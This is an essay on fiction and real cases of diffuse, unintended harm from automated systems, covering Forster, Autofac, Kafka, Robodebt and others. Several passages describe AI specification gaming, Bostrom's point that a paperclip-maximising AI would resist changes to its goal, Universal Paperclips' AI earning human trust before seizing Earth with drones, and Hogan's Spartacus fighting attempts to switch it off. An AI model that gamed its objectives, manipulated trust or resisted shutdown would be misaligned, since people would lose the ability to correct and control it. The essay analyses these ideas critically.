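The law has long held people and companies responsible for harm they did not intend. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is liable, and in many countries a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Public inquiries into failures of automated systems, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and Britain's Horizon scandal, have criticised people who knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

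Nobody seems to have intended the American hospital program's bias, but the people who could correct it were not hard to find. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, and together they tried a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A film about this could show the meeting at which somebody chose cost as the thing to predict, without making anyone a villain.

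## Fiction of machines that outlive their purpose

Another answer to the charge is that science fiction has told stories of diffuse failure for more than a century, but people pay more attention to the villains. The media scholar Lance Strate came close to saying this in a blog post about Tufekci's essay on *Game of Thrones*. He admired the essay but remarked that science fiction is often sociological already, and that people often criticise its storytelling for that reason.

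Science fiction writers had made similar claims long before. Russ (1975) argued in *Towards an Aesthetic of Science Fiction* that the genre's protagonists are "always collective, never individual persons". In his essay "Social Science Fiction" (1953), Isaac Asimov sorted the genre's plots into three kinds, which All The Tropes' *Asimov's Three Kinds of Science Fiction* summarises as gadget, adventure and social. He imagined three writers in 1880 who each have the idea of a horseless carriage. The first writes about inventing it, the second writes about a chase in it, and the third takes the carriage for granted and writes about the traffic.

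None of this shows that the genre tells stories without villains. A collective protagonist can still have a single enemy, as humanity does in the *Terminator* films, and Strate made his remark in a single sentence, without examples. Answering the question requires stories in which a machine does great harm that nobody intended. A few such stories can show that the genre covers diffuse failure, but not how often it does or how many people notice.

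### Complaints that go nowhere

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) is set in a future where nearly everyone lives alone underground, in identical rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music from her armchair, is content with this life. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants to see her in person and to walk on the earth's surface.

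Dependence on the Machine grows through small steps that seem sensible to the people taking them. Every bed is the same size, because a second size would mean altering the Machine. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, reasoning that an athlete would be miserable in such a room. Later they abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface. A few lecturers object that they can no longer study their subjects, but relent when they find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from other lectures. When the air is failing at the end, people in the tunnels scream for respirators.

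The failure in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" comes from accumulated delegation. A Central Committee announces the changes, but Forster writes that it no more caused them than kings caused the wars of their time. It gave in to pressures that nobody could trace. The Machine's designers left full instructions, but each of their successors learned only a part. Eventually nobody understood the whole Machine, and people served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

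Then the repair system begins to fail. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix them shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, the menders tell her that it accepts complaints only through them and that they will forward hers "in its turn". They refuse to say whether anyone else has complained, so she can't tell how widespread the trouble is.

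In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti comes to hear the sighs that interrupt her music as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) connects this to the phrase "good enough", which early in the story describes the crude image of Kuno on Vashti's screen. People who had accepted that standard for everything else accepted it for breakdowns too. Vaughan found much the same at NASA, where engineers came to tolerate kinds of damage that a shuttle had already survived.

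One day, however, the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and nobody can get used to going without sleep. People respond to this correlated failure by looking for a villain. They decide that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and they call for his death. The menders calm everyone down by admitting that the Mending Apparatus is broken. A famous lecturer says that the Apparatus has treated people well in the past and deserves their patience. Officials ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but it is in France. Finally communication stops, then light and air, and the city's inhabitants die.

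Kuno thinks the Machine has a mind. He tells his mother that it is the only thing that really lives underground, and that it would let people die if it could work without them. After he visits the surface, white mechanical worms drag him back down, and one of them kills a woman who has come to help him. But the worms are repair equipment that had come to mend the hole he made, and the plot works just as well if the Machine wants nothing. Nearly everyone else personifies the Machine more than Kuno does, by praying to it. Their reverence is part of the failure, because people who worship a machine are slow to conclude that it is badly run.

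Forster's story is an impressive precedent, but it leaves out much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. No company profits from the Machine, and no rival forces anyone to use it. Forster mostly blames humanity's "desire for comfort", which faults everybody and gives readers little idea of what to change. His people also die because the Machine breaks down, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose their influence while the machines keep working.

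### Factories that nobody can switch off

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, which makes matters worse because both halves go on fetching water. This is about the simplest possible case of specification gaming, because the broom does exactly what the apprentice ordered and the order didn't say when to stop. The apprentice curses the broom as a creature from hell, but it has no mind of its own. Someone who knew the word would have prevented the flood, and the poem ends when the sorcerer comes home and says it.

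Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to warn about machines that take instructions literally. Walt Disney had already cast Mickey Mouse as the apprentice in *Fantasia* (1940). The story is famous, but most people who know it probably don't think of it as a story about AI.

Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) tells the same story as "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", except that nobody returns who knows how to stop the machines. During a world war, an institute built a network of automatic factories to keep people supplied. The war is over, but it destroyed the knowledge of how to give the factories new instructions. They keep delivering food, razor blades and radios to the survivors while using up the planet's minerals. A man called O'Neill leads the efforts to stop them.

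1. He and two men from another settlement smash a delivery in front of the truck that brought it. The truck contacts its factory and drops an identical load.
2. They put the goods back on the truck, which tips them out again as fast as they can lift them.
3. They taste the milk and pretend to be disgusted, and the truck gives them a form listing possible defects. O'Neill expects the factory to test the milk and dismiss any ordinary complaint, so they write that it is "thoroughly pizzled", a word he has made up. This gets a result, and the factory sends a talking machine to investigate.
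4. O'Neill tells the machine that "pizzled" describes a product nobody needs. It replies that people need milk and have no other source. The network will shut down only when its output merely duplicates what people make for themselves, and they are making nothing.
5. One of the other men attacks the machine with a steel pipe. A repair team collects the pieces, and an exact duplicate comes in to explain that wasting materials is bad for humans. O'Neill had expected something like this, since a factory whose fence he once short-circuited had built a better one.
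6. The factories in Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten. The survivors strip it from surgical instruments and cutting tools and leave it in a heap the same distance from each. The two factories go to war over it, and others join in.

The sixth plan succeeds, but it ruins the people who thought of it. Deliveries stop at once. A year later the settlements are falling apart, and their inhabitants farm with crude tools they hammered out by hand. As O'Neill watches a missile destroy the local factory, he wonders aloud whether this was what they had wanted.

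The shutdown rule is the cleverest part of the story. Somebody at the institute had evidently thought about how to end the programme, and the rule is sensible because people would starve if the network stopped too early. But people can't start producing while the network holds all the equipment and takes the raw materials, so the factories follow the rule as written and defeat its purpose without any cunning. The complaint form has a similar flaw. People can use it to report a bad product, but it has no box for a product they no longer want.

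Removing one factory would change little because the others are just like it, and a new network with the same rule would behave the same way. Dick also makes clear that the factories have no mind to hate. The talking machine introduces itself with a recorded warning that it is purposeful but "not capable of conceptual thought". But his narration sometimes describes a factory as if it had a mind. When the last ore cart crawls home, watched by an enemy missile, the factory "debated" whether to let it in and is "frantically eager" as it opens the door.

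At the end, O'Neill finds a sealed level deep in the ruins that is still running. It is firing capsules into the sky, each full of tiny machines that start building a miniature factory where they land. He wonders whether some of them will reach other planets. In 1976 Dick wrote that the writer Thomas Disch had seen the story as an early ecological warning, but that he himself had been thinking that automated factories might develop a living thing's instinct for survival. On that reading the factory has a motive after all, though not quite a mind. The story equally well allows that the designers planned the capsules to replace a bombed factory.

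Noessel's *Untold AI* ranks the television version, an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, among the ten best screen stories for sticking to the science while telling a good story. In one respect, its specification gaming goes further than that in Dick's story. A rebel called Emily learns that humans died out in the war and that the factory, which still needed customers, built replicas, including her and everyone she knows. But the episode also gives the factory an elegant android spokeswoman to argue with, and Emily turns out to be a copy of the woman who designed the system. She brings the factory down with code hidden in her own mind. With these changes, the answer to the replacement question becomes yes, and the designer's copy stops the machine much as the returning sorcerer does in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

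Ray Bradbury had already described a machine with nobody left to serve. In "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automated house in California goes on cooking breakfast and announcing birthdays after a nuclear blast has killed the family. Then a tree falls through the kitchen window and starts a fire. The story is weak evidence that fiction covers diffuse failure, though people often group it with *Autofac*. The house hurts nobody, so removing it would save no one, and the harm comes from a war that people fought offstage. Bradbury also treats the house as a character from the start. Its fear of intruders borders on "mechanical paranoia", and it fights for its life in the fire.

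### Orders that machines carry out too well

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) are polite black robots whose purpose is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small American town and offer to do all the householders' work in return for their property. The main character, Underhill, sells ordinary robots and goes out of business, but his wife is delighted with the humanoids at first. They gradually forbid cooking because it involves knives, driving because it causes accidents, and most sports because they can break bones, and they operate on the brains of people who are unhappy about this.

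Williamson's story combines specification gaming with accumulated delegation. The humanoids keep people safe but defeat every purpose that safety might serve, and the townspeople let them in one household at a time because the help is good. The story is closely relevant to last November's argument about handing decisions to AI, because the humanoids extend the safety case for self-driving cars until nobody is allowed to drive.

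The replacement question is harder to answer here than for *Autofac*, because the story has a central mind from the beginning, though not a malicious one. One computer on a distant planet controls every humanoid, and destroying it would free everyone. The humanoids' inventor, an old man called Sledge, tries to destroy it and fails. He meant well too, having built the humanoids to end war. Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), is closer to an ordinary war story because it sets people with psychic powers against the machines.

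James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) opens on the Moon, where engineers assign a computer network to clear a ridge for a construction project. They expect it to send earth-moving machines, which would take days. Instead, the network takes over an electromagnetic catapult, which normally launches lunar material into space, and bombards the ridge with rock. The ridge is gone within minutes, and two people working nearby barely survive.

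This opening explains specification gaming in a few pages, about as clearly as any textbook. Like the boat in CoastRunners, the network found a better strategy for the goal it had. Nobody had told it to avoid killing people, because a human engineer would not have needed to be told. Replacing it with another planner with the same order and the same gap in its knowledge would not help.

Most of the novel, however, is about an experiment that the accident provokes. Scientists install a more advanced system, Spartacus, on a space station and deliberately attack it to find out whether people could still switch such a system off. Spartacus learns to defend itself and fights a war with the crew, then makes peace when it works out that they are thinking beings too. Hogan probably returned to a machine with a mind because a planning error is over in minutes, whereas an opponent that learns can keep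 a plot going for hundreds of pages.

### Playing the paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the paperclip example to show that a superintelligence need not have motives like a person's. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The paperclip maker would resist any attempt to change its goal, because it judges every option by its current goal and the change would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom also offered this point as reassurance, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would have the same reason to stay friendly.

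Nobody in Bostrom's paperclip example intends any harm. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goal, and the AI turns the earth, and later parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom also described a subtler failure, in which people get a world that looks desirable and find out too late that they have lost something essential. He still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers.

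Frank Lantz, who taught game design at New York University, turned the example into a browser game, *Universal Paperclips* (2017). It is a clicker, a type of game in which players do little except make a number rise and spend what they earn to make it rise faster. Lantz wrote it partly to teach himself a programming language, and about two million people played it, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*.

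Universal Paperclips opens with a count of zero and a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells clips, buys wire and adjusts the price, which feels like running a small business. After 100 clicks, the player can buy machines that make clips automatically. After 2,000 clips, the player, who turns out to be an AI, can add computing power, but only as far as humans trust it. Doing favours for humans earns trust, with 20 points for curing male baldness and 12 for world peace. When the AI is powerful enough, the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, and a message announces that all the resources of Earth are now available for making clips.

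Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, points out that the screen displays only information that helps to make paperclips. Public demand matters while people are buying clips but not after the drones arrive, so people disappear from the screen and the player never sees anyone die. A player who is busy improving the wire supply may not wonder what happened to the people.

The next stages use up the planet and then the universe. Lantz said in Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips* that human brains are not naturally suited to understanding exponential growth, and that clicker games let people feel it. The final total is about 3 followed by 55 zeros, or about 184 doublings from a single clip. Earth supplies about 6 followed by 27 zeros, or 92 doublings. A player who has just used up the planet is therefore halfway through the doublings but has made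 far less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the clips. Repeated delegation reduces control along the same kind of curve, and people may find that just as hard to feel.

The AI makes paperclips because it is programmed to, and the player makes them because the game's rules require it. Schmalzer concludes that both become the paperclip maximiser, and compares this to the experience of gamblers at slot machines, who describe a trance in which they can no longer tell whether they or the machine is playing. Lantz has described the experience as being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal".

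Within the fiction, the answer to the replacement question is yes, as it is for Bostrom's original, because without that one AI the clip-making stops. But replacing the player of *Universal Paperclips* would make no difference, since anyone who plays to the end uses up the universe. The game can show this in a way the prose stories can't, because its players are the replacements and can watch themselves do it. Readers of *Autofac* have to take the author's word that another network would have behaved the same way.

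It is less clear what players learn from Universal Paperclips. People also shoot strangers in video games without becoming dangerous, so a willingness to destroy an imaginary universe proves little about real AI. A player can also get bored and close the window. Some critics thought the game was about capitalism, much as Chiang treats runaway optimisers as portraits of corporations. Lantz said he was an optimist. He thought people misunderstood Bostrom's point, which was that such a disaster is possible, not that it is likely.

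Even this game brings in an enemy. In the last stage the player sends out probes that copy themselves, and has to decide how much independence to give them. Independent probes are more useful, but some of them abandon the mission, which the game calls value drift. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces a late-game screen in which almost 8% of all the probes built so far have deserted. The deserters fight the player's probes for control of space, and from their side the player is the villain. When they have lost and hardly anything remains to turn into clips, they are the only other characters left, and their leader sends the player a series of messages. Universal Paperclips Wiki's *But Now You Too Must Face the Drift* records one that reads, "Look around you. There is no matter." The leader offers the player a fresh start in another universe.

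## Fiction of automated bureaucracy

The factories in *Autofac* keep producing because nobody is left who can give them new orders. In satires of bureaucracy, the offices are full of people, any of whom could notice the mistake, but the harm still happens.

### Kafka's courts and offices

Franz Kafka knew offices well from his fourteen years at an institute in Prague that insured workers against accidents. In his novel *The Trial* (1925), two warders arrest a bank official called Josef K. They can't tell him the charge because they are too junior to know it. He still hasn't learned it a year later, when two men stab him to death.

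In Kafka's *The Trial*, K.'s lawyer explains why nobody can help. An official receives a file without knowing where it came from, does his part, and passes it on without knowing where it goes next. Each official can follow the rules perfectly without ever seeing the whole case, so none of them can tell that it makes no sense.

Appeals only add to the process. A painter who knows the judges tells K. that he has never heard of a full acquittal. The lower judges can grant an apparent acquittal, but the file stays in circulation, and any judge who picks it up later can order a new arrest. K. can instead keep his case at its earliest stage forever if he keeps attending hearings. Even a successful complaint doesn't help him. After he tells the court that the warders took his clothes, he finds a man whipping the warders for it, but his own case continues as before.

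*The Castle* (1926) traces one error in detail. A land surveyor, also called K., arrives in a village that doesn't need one. The mayor says that years ago a department ordered the village to appoint a surveyor, and the village replied that it had no use for one. The reply went to the wrong department, where only the empty folder arrived. An official named Sordini, famous for his conscientiousness, sent the folder back for completion. The mayor couldn't find the papers, his vague answer made Sordini suspicious, and a huge correspondence followed. The castle has many offices that check other offices, but they work on the principle that errors don't happen.

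An equally careful official in Sordini's place would have written the same letters, though a lazier one might have let the matter drop. Neither *The Castle* nor *The Trial* contains anyone whose removal would put things right. Many critics, however, read the court in *The Trial* as a picture of religious judgement or of K.'s own guilt. On those readings, it would be a mistake to treat the novel as a study of how offices fail.

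### From a book club to a death sentence

In Gordon R. Dickson's short story "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), the clerks use computers. The story consists entirely of letters, memos and punch cards, the stiff cards on which computers of the time stored data. Walter A. Child's book club sends him a damaged copy of *Kim*. He returns it and asks for a replacement or his money back, but the club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*, which he also returns. Each office that then handles the dispute acts on what the previous one told it.

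| Office | What it takes as given | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Book club | Child has a book he hasn't paid for | Bills him for $4.98 and ignores his letters |
| Debt collectors and lawyers | The debt is real | Add charges and win a court judgment |
| Records office in Child's home town | The number on the court's card refers to a crime | Moves the case from civil to criminal records, as a kidnapping |
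| Police | A court has convicted a kidnapper | Arrest Child at the book club, where he is asking for his $4.98 |
| Judge | The conviction is sound, though the trial record is missing | Asks whether the victim came to any harm |
| Statistics office | Somebody wants facts about Robert Louis Stevenson | Replies that he is dead |
| Sentencing court | The kidnapper's victim is dead | Sentences Child to death |
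| State mail-routing service | An urgent document needs the right form | Returns the governor's pardon undelivered |

The sender's superior must sign the form, but a governor has no superior. Dickson ends the story there, with nothing left to prevent the execution.

Part of the joke is that each change is small. The website post *Computer makes mistake over a late library book* (2018) reproduces a police message about a man called "A. Walter" and the kidnap of a "child named Robert Louis Stevenson". The customer's surname, Child, has become a description of the victim.

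ICT in Education's *Dystopian visions* blames inflexible programs that never ask for human input. That is true of the book club, but people handle several of the later steps and do no better. One official vaguely associates the name Stevenson with pirates and buried treasure, and concludes that the victim was a gangster.

Child's case passes through eight offices. If each office checked the case independently and had an even chance of spotting the mistake, all eight would miss it only once in 256 cases (0.5^8). But eight offices are no safer than one if each assumes that the one before has checked, so replacing any single clerk with another who makes the same assumption would not change the outcome.

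### The wrong man in the right file

In Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil* (1985), the Ministry of Information wants to arrest Archibald Tuttle, a heating engineer who does repairs without the paperwork. An official swats an insect, which falls into a printer and turns "Tuttle" into "Buttle" on one form. On Christmas Eve, armed police come through the ceiling of the Buttle family's home and take the father away, and a polite official gives his wife a receipt for him.

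Buttle dies under interrogation. The ministry charges prisoners for their interrogations, so its records show that it has billed the wrong man. A clerk, Sam Lowry, takes Buttle's widow a refund cheque. She asks him what they have done with the body, and he seems hardly prepared for the question.

Jack Lint, an old friend of Sam's, killed Buttle. Lint is a cheerful father of triplets, and one of his small daughters plays in his office while he works next door. Gilliam gave the part to Michael Palin, a likeable British comedian. When Sam raises the mistake, Lint denies that he made one. He says that someone delivered the wrong man to him as the right man, and that he accepted him in good faith. He also says it wasn't his fault that Buttle's heart condition didn't appear on Tuttle's file. Both excuses are accurate, but Lint doesn't mention in either that his job is to torture people.

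Without the insect, Buttle would have lived, but the police would have brought in Tuttle, and Lint would have had the correct medical file when he tortured him. The misprint makes the procedure look absurd, but fixing it would only have made the ministry better at hurting its intended targets. Replacing Lint wouldn't help much either, since the next interrogator would receive the same prisoners. At the end of the film Lint's prisoner is Sam, and Lint is mostly upset that their friendship might damage his career.

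Lint is ordinary but still guilty. Like Steinbeck's tractor driver, he can say that somebody else would do the job. *Brazil* lets him make that case, yet he still horrifies viewers, which suggests that a story can explain a system without excusing the people who work in it.

### "Computer says no"

The best-known joke about automated decisions is "Computer says no", from the BBC sketch show *Little Britain*. David Walliams plays Carol Beer, a bored bank worker who later has other desk jobs. When customers ask her for something reasonable, she types for a while, looks at the screen, says the line and coughs at them. In a hospital sketch, a mother brings in her young daughter to have her tonsils out, but the computer lists the girl for a double hip replacement.

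It is never clear how much of this is the computer's doing. A kinder receptionist would at least telephone a doctor, so for the little girl the answer to the replacement question is probably yes. For the bank customer it depends on whether the bank lets its staff overrule the computer, which is unclear from the sketch. People use the catchphrase both about systems that leave staff no choice and about staff who could help but prefer to use the system as an excuse, which may be why it has lasted so long. Ted Chiang worried that executives would use AI as an excuse in the same way.

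### One instruction at a time

In Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), the robotic takeover starts at a burger restaurant in North Carolina. Manna is a program that runs on a PC in the back corner. It uses data from the cash registers to predict when the bins will be full, and it gives the staff orders through headsets, one small step at a time. When a worker is sent to clean the restroom, Manna tells her to put a warning cone outside the door. After she does so and says "OK", it tells her to prop the door open.

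The teenage narrator finds the job easier this way, and some of the staff like having a manager that never yells or flirts with them. The workers' output nearly doubles. The chain cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid restaurant jobs, mostly in management, and its rivals install similar software because they can't compete without it.

New versions of the program take over more decisions. Manna starts phoning people to come in at short notice and later fires those who are late. Then it begins timing each task. A worker who spends 4 minutes 10 seconds on a task that averages 3 minutes 30 seconds hears the word "lagging", and the program fires anyone who lags consistently.

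Brain doesn't work out how such a rule changes the average. Suppose five workers take 180, 195, 210, 225 and 240 seconds to do a job, an average of 210. If the program fires the two slowest and hires two people who take 210 seconds each, the average falls to 201. Three of the five workers are now slower than average, including one who was exactly average before and hasn't slowed down, though nobody had to decide to speed up the work.

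The programs also exchange records, so a worker fired by one employer has trouble finding another job anywhere. In Brain's telling, this gives Manna its power over people. It is a correlated failure, much like that of the ten lenders who share a model. Wages fall to the legal minimum because no employer has a reason to offer more.

Removing Manna from one restaurant, or even removing the chain that first bought it, would change little once every competitor has a similar system. But Brain keeps the owners in view. When the narrator's father first sees the headset, he says its purpose is to make the chain's founder rich, and the founder does get richer. For Brain, changing who owns the technology would matter far more than replacing it. In the later chapters, the narrator moves to a community where much the same technology gives everyone a comfortable life because everyone owns a share of it.

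The premise no longer seems far-fetched. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the chain's trial of an AI voice called Patty in 500 American restaurants. Patty can recite recipes and tracks how friendly employees are to customers. Unlike Manna, which abolished the manager's job, Patty assists human managers, for example by telling them when the Diet Coke runs low.

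### A customer who is wrong about what he wants

The German comedian Marc-Uwe Kling set his novel *QualityLand* (2017) in a country where companies know their customers so well that nobody needs to order anything. A drone from TheShop, the dominant online retailer, brings a man called Peter Jobless a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator. He doesn't want it and tries to return it. TheShop refuses on the grounds that it delivers only what people want, so he must want it.

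The complaint form in *Autofac* has no box for a product that people no longer need, and TheShop's complaint process leaves out the same case. Its system treats Peter's profile as better evidence of what he wants than anything he says, so a complaint can't correct the profile. Peter realises that much else in his life depends on it. The profile affects which news, products and people he comes across, and a person who only meets what suits his profile will gradually come to resemble it.

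Peter eventually confronts TheShop's boss, but the boss neither chose the dolphin nor wrote Peter's profile. A new boss could accept the return in a minute, but that would help only Peter. To help everyone with a wrong profile, TheShop would have to accept a customer's word over its own prediction, and so admit that its predictions can be wrong.

### Robodebt

Something close to Dickson's plot happened to hundreds of thousands of people in Australia. From 2015 the government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report.

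The scheme depended on income averaging. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office held a figure for their yearly earnings. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported.

Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income.

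- The year's income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- Averaging assigns A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 to every fortnight.
- In the 13 fortnights on benefit, the person reported nothing and the scheme sees A$1,000, so it finds 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000 of undeclared income.

Averaging also understates the person's earnings while working by the same A$13,000, but no benefit was due in those months, so the two errors don't cancel out. At 2016 rates, a single person's unemployment benefit was about A$530 a fortnight, and an income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduced it to almost nothing. This claimant would therefore face a bill of nearly A$7,000 despite having reported their income truthfully.

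The method works only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits don't. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the royal commission, gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't line up with the tax year. Government staff had used averaging before, but had usually checked with employers too. Under the new scheme, the people who received the letters had to prove the figures wrong, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010.

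According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A Federal Court case ended the use of averaging in November 2019, and the next year the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts.

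### What the satirists got right and what they missed

Much of this could have come from the fiction. The scheme treated a calculated figure as a fact, debt collectors treated the debt as real, and the alleged debtor had to disprove a debt that nobody had established. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the inquiry's view that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

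Robodebt had a counterpart to Kafka's apparent acquittal. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but each ruling cancelled only that person's debt. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, from Community Legal Centres Australia, notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme carried on. The government could have appealed to a higher level, which would have tested the method in public, but it accepted its losses and kept sending letters.

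The satirists didn't anticipate how much warning real officials would get. In Dickson's story, Child repeatedly explains the mistake to offices that can't or won't understand him. In Australia, government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging didn't comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet the next year omitted that advice. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, and officials left its advice in draft. Front-line staff also complained.

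Officials also chose averaging deliberately, because it was cheap and promised large savings, whereas the insect in the printer was an accident. In a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes remarked on how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal, and on how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

The replacement question therefore has a different answer here than in most of the fiction. Another computer would have done the same division, but one senior official who insisted on showing cabinet the legal advice might have stopped the scheme before it began. That also makes Robodebt a poor example of the institutional drift that Vaughan found at NASA. At NASA the standard itself shifted over several years, whereas Australian officials ignored a law that had not changed.

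The royal commission referred several people for possible further action. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six of them, came out that March, more than a decade after the first legal warning. Ministers have an interest in presenting such a scheme as a computer problem, which its nickname helps them do, while their opponents have an interest in blaming the ministers. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* contains a statement blaming "Liberal Ministers" for ignoring warnings. The statement came from the rival party, which had since come to power, but the evidence supports it on this point.

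### Whether laughter helps

Kafka's friend Max Brod recalled that Kafka laughed so much while reading the first chapter of *The Trial* aloud that he had to stop. Critics have long disagreed about whether laughing at a procedure helps anyone change it.

The philosopher Henri Bergson argued in *Laughter* (1900) that people laugh when someone behaves like a machine in a situation that calls for judgement, and that the laughter is a mild punishment that makes people more flexible. In one of his examples, customs officers bravely help to rescue passengers from a shipwreck near Dieppe, then ask them whether they have anything to declare. On Bergson's theory, Carol Beer, the *Little Britain* character who turns people away with "computer says no", is useful because nobody wants to be like her, and a customer who repeats the phrase to a clerk is asking the clerk to think.

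Slavoj Žižek took the opposite view in *The Sublime Object of Ideology* (1989). He argued that modern institutions don't need people to believe in them, and that ironic distance lets people go on obeying rules they find ridiculous. The novelist Jonathan Coe made a similar complaint about British political comedy in his essay "Sinking Giggling into the Sea" (2013), which suggested that laughing at the powerful can replace protest instead of encouraging it. By this reasoning, people can joke about a computer system that makes them fill in the same form three times and still comply with it.

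Some experimental evidence supports each side. In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested comedy about social issues on students. The students paid close attention to the funny messages and argued with them less, but tended to dismiss them as jokes. The study was about comedians' opinions, not stories about offices, so it bears on *Brazil* only indirectly.

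Satire may also draw attention to the wrong part of a failure. The person whose question prompted the post about Dickson's story remembered a library book and a computerised system that "takes over", but not the judge or the clerks. One person's memory proves little, but critics of villain stories would predict this change, in which a machine gets the blame for what a chain of people did.

Robodebt suggests a limit to what even a perfect satire could achieve. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), APRA's overview of the inquiry's report, notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Newspapers had explained the averaging error, and victims were publishing their letters online. The government kept going for almost three more years, until it faced a court case it expected to lose. Britain's Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution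 of innocent sub-postmasters, also went on for years after journalists exposed it. In both cases, plenty of people could see the failure but didn't have the power to stop it.

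## Fiction of software that acts without a mind

Since the 1970s, several novelists have written about programs that spread through a network, make choices and act on them without understanding any of it. These programs play the same part as a clerk who passes on a mistaken file, except that the clerk could understand the mistake. The programs' purpose still has to come from somewhere, and most of these novelists either give the programs a creator with a plan or make them conscious.

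### The tapeworm

In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), one data network holds every American's identity, credit and secrets. Nickie Haflinger has run away from a secret facility where the government trained gifted children. He lives under a series of false names by rewriting his own records. Programs called tapeworms already move through this network, and early in the book a man with a grudge sets one on Haflinger. It moves to another part of the network whenever somebody enters Haflinger's credit code, and killing it could take days.

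At the end Haflinger releases a much bigger tapeworm, which publishes what the government and companies have been hiding. The worm keeps spare copies of each part on other machines, so when somebody deletes a part, it sends a new head to collect the spares and put them back. It also adds code to itself as it travels, and Haflinger no longer knows exactly what is in it.

This is hard to stop because a single surviving copy can rebuild the rest. If officials clean 1,000 machines with a 99% chance of success on each, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The only sure method is to demolish the network, which nobody can do without losing everything else that runs on it.

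The mindless worm serves a purpose that Haflinger, who wrote it, readily explains. The villains are the people who run the secret facility. Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A* (2017) opens with Haflinger's view that absolute evil is "treating another human being as a thing". Brunner wants readers to cheer for software that nobody can switch off, because it corrects a wrong that many officials and companies committed together.

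### A hundred dead machines

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 computers that mostly stood idle at night. They wrote programs that could spread across the idle machines and use them all at once. A colleague pointed out the resemblance to Brunner's novel, and they called the programs worms. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with Haflinger's boast about his tapeworm.

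Each worm consisted of segments, one per computer. A segment checked whether another computer was idle and, if so, sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the program. The segments kept exchanging status messages. When one stopped sending them, the others treated it as failed and searched for a replacement. A worm couldn't take over a computer that somebody was using, and it couldn't damage anyone's files because Shoch and Hupp left out the software for writing to disks.

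Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines one night and found dozens of computers crashed in the morning. When anyone restarted one, it ran briefly before the worm loaded its program and crashed it again. That left the worm a segment short, so it searched for another machine. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between computers. They couldn't tell which machines still held live segments, and some were in locked rooms. They had worried about something like this and had built in a special message to stop every worm. It worked, but 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

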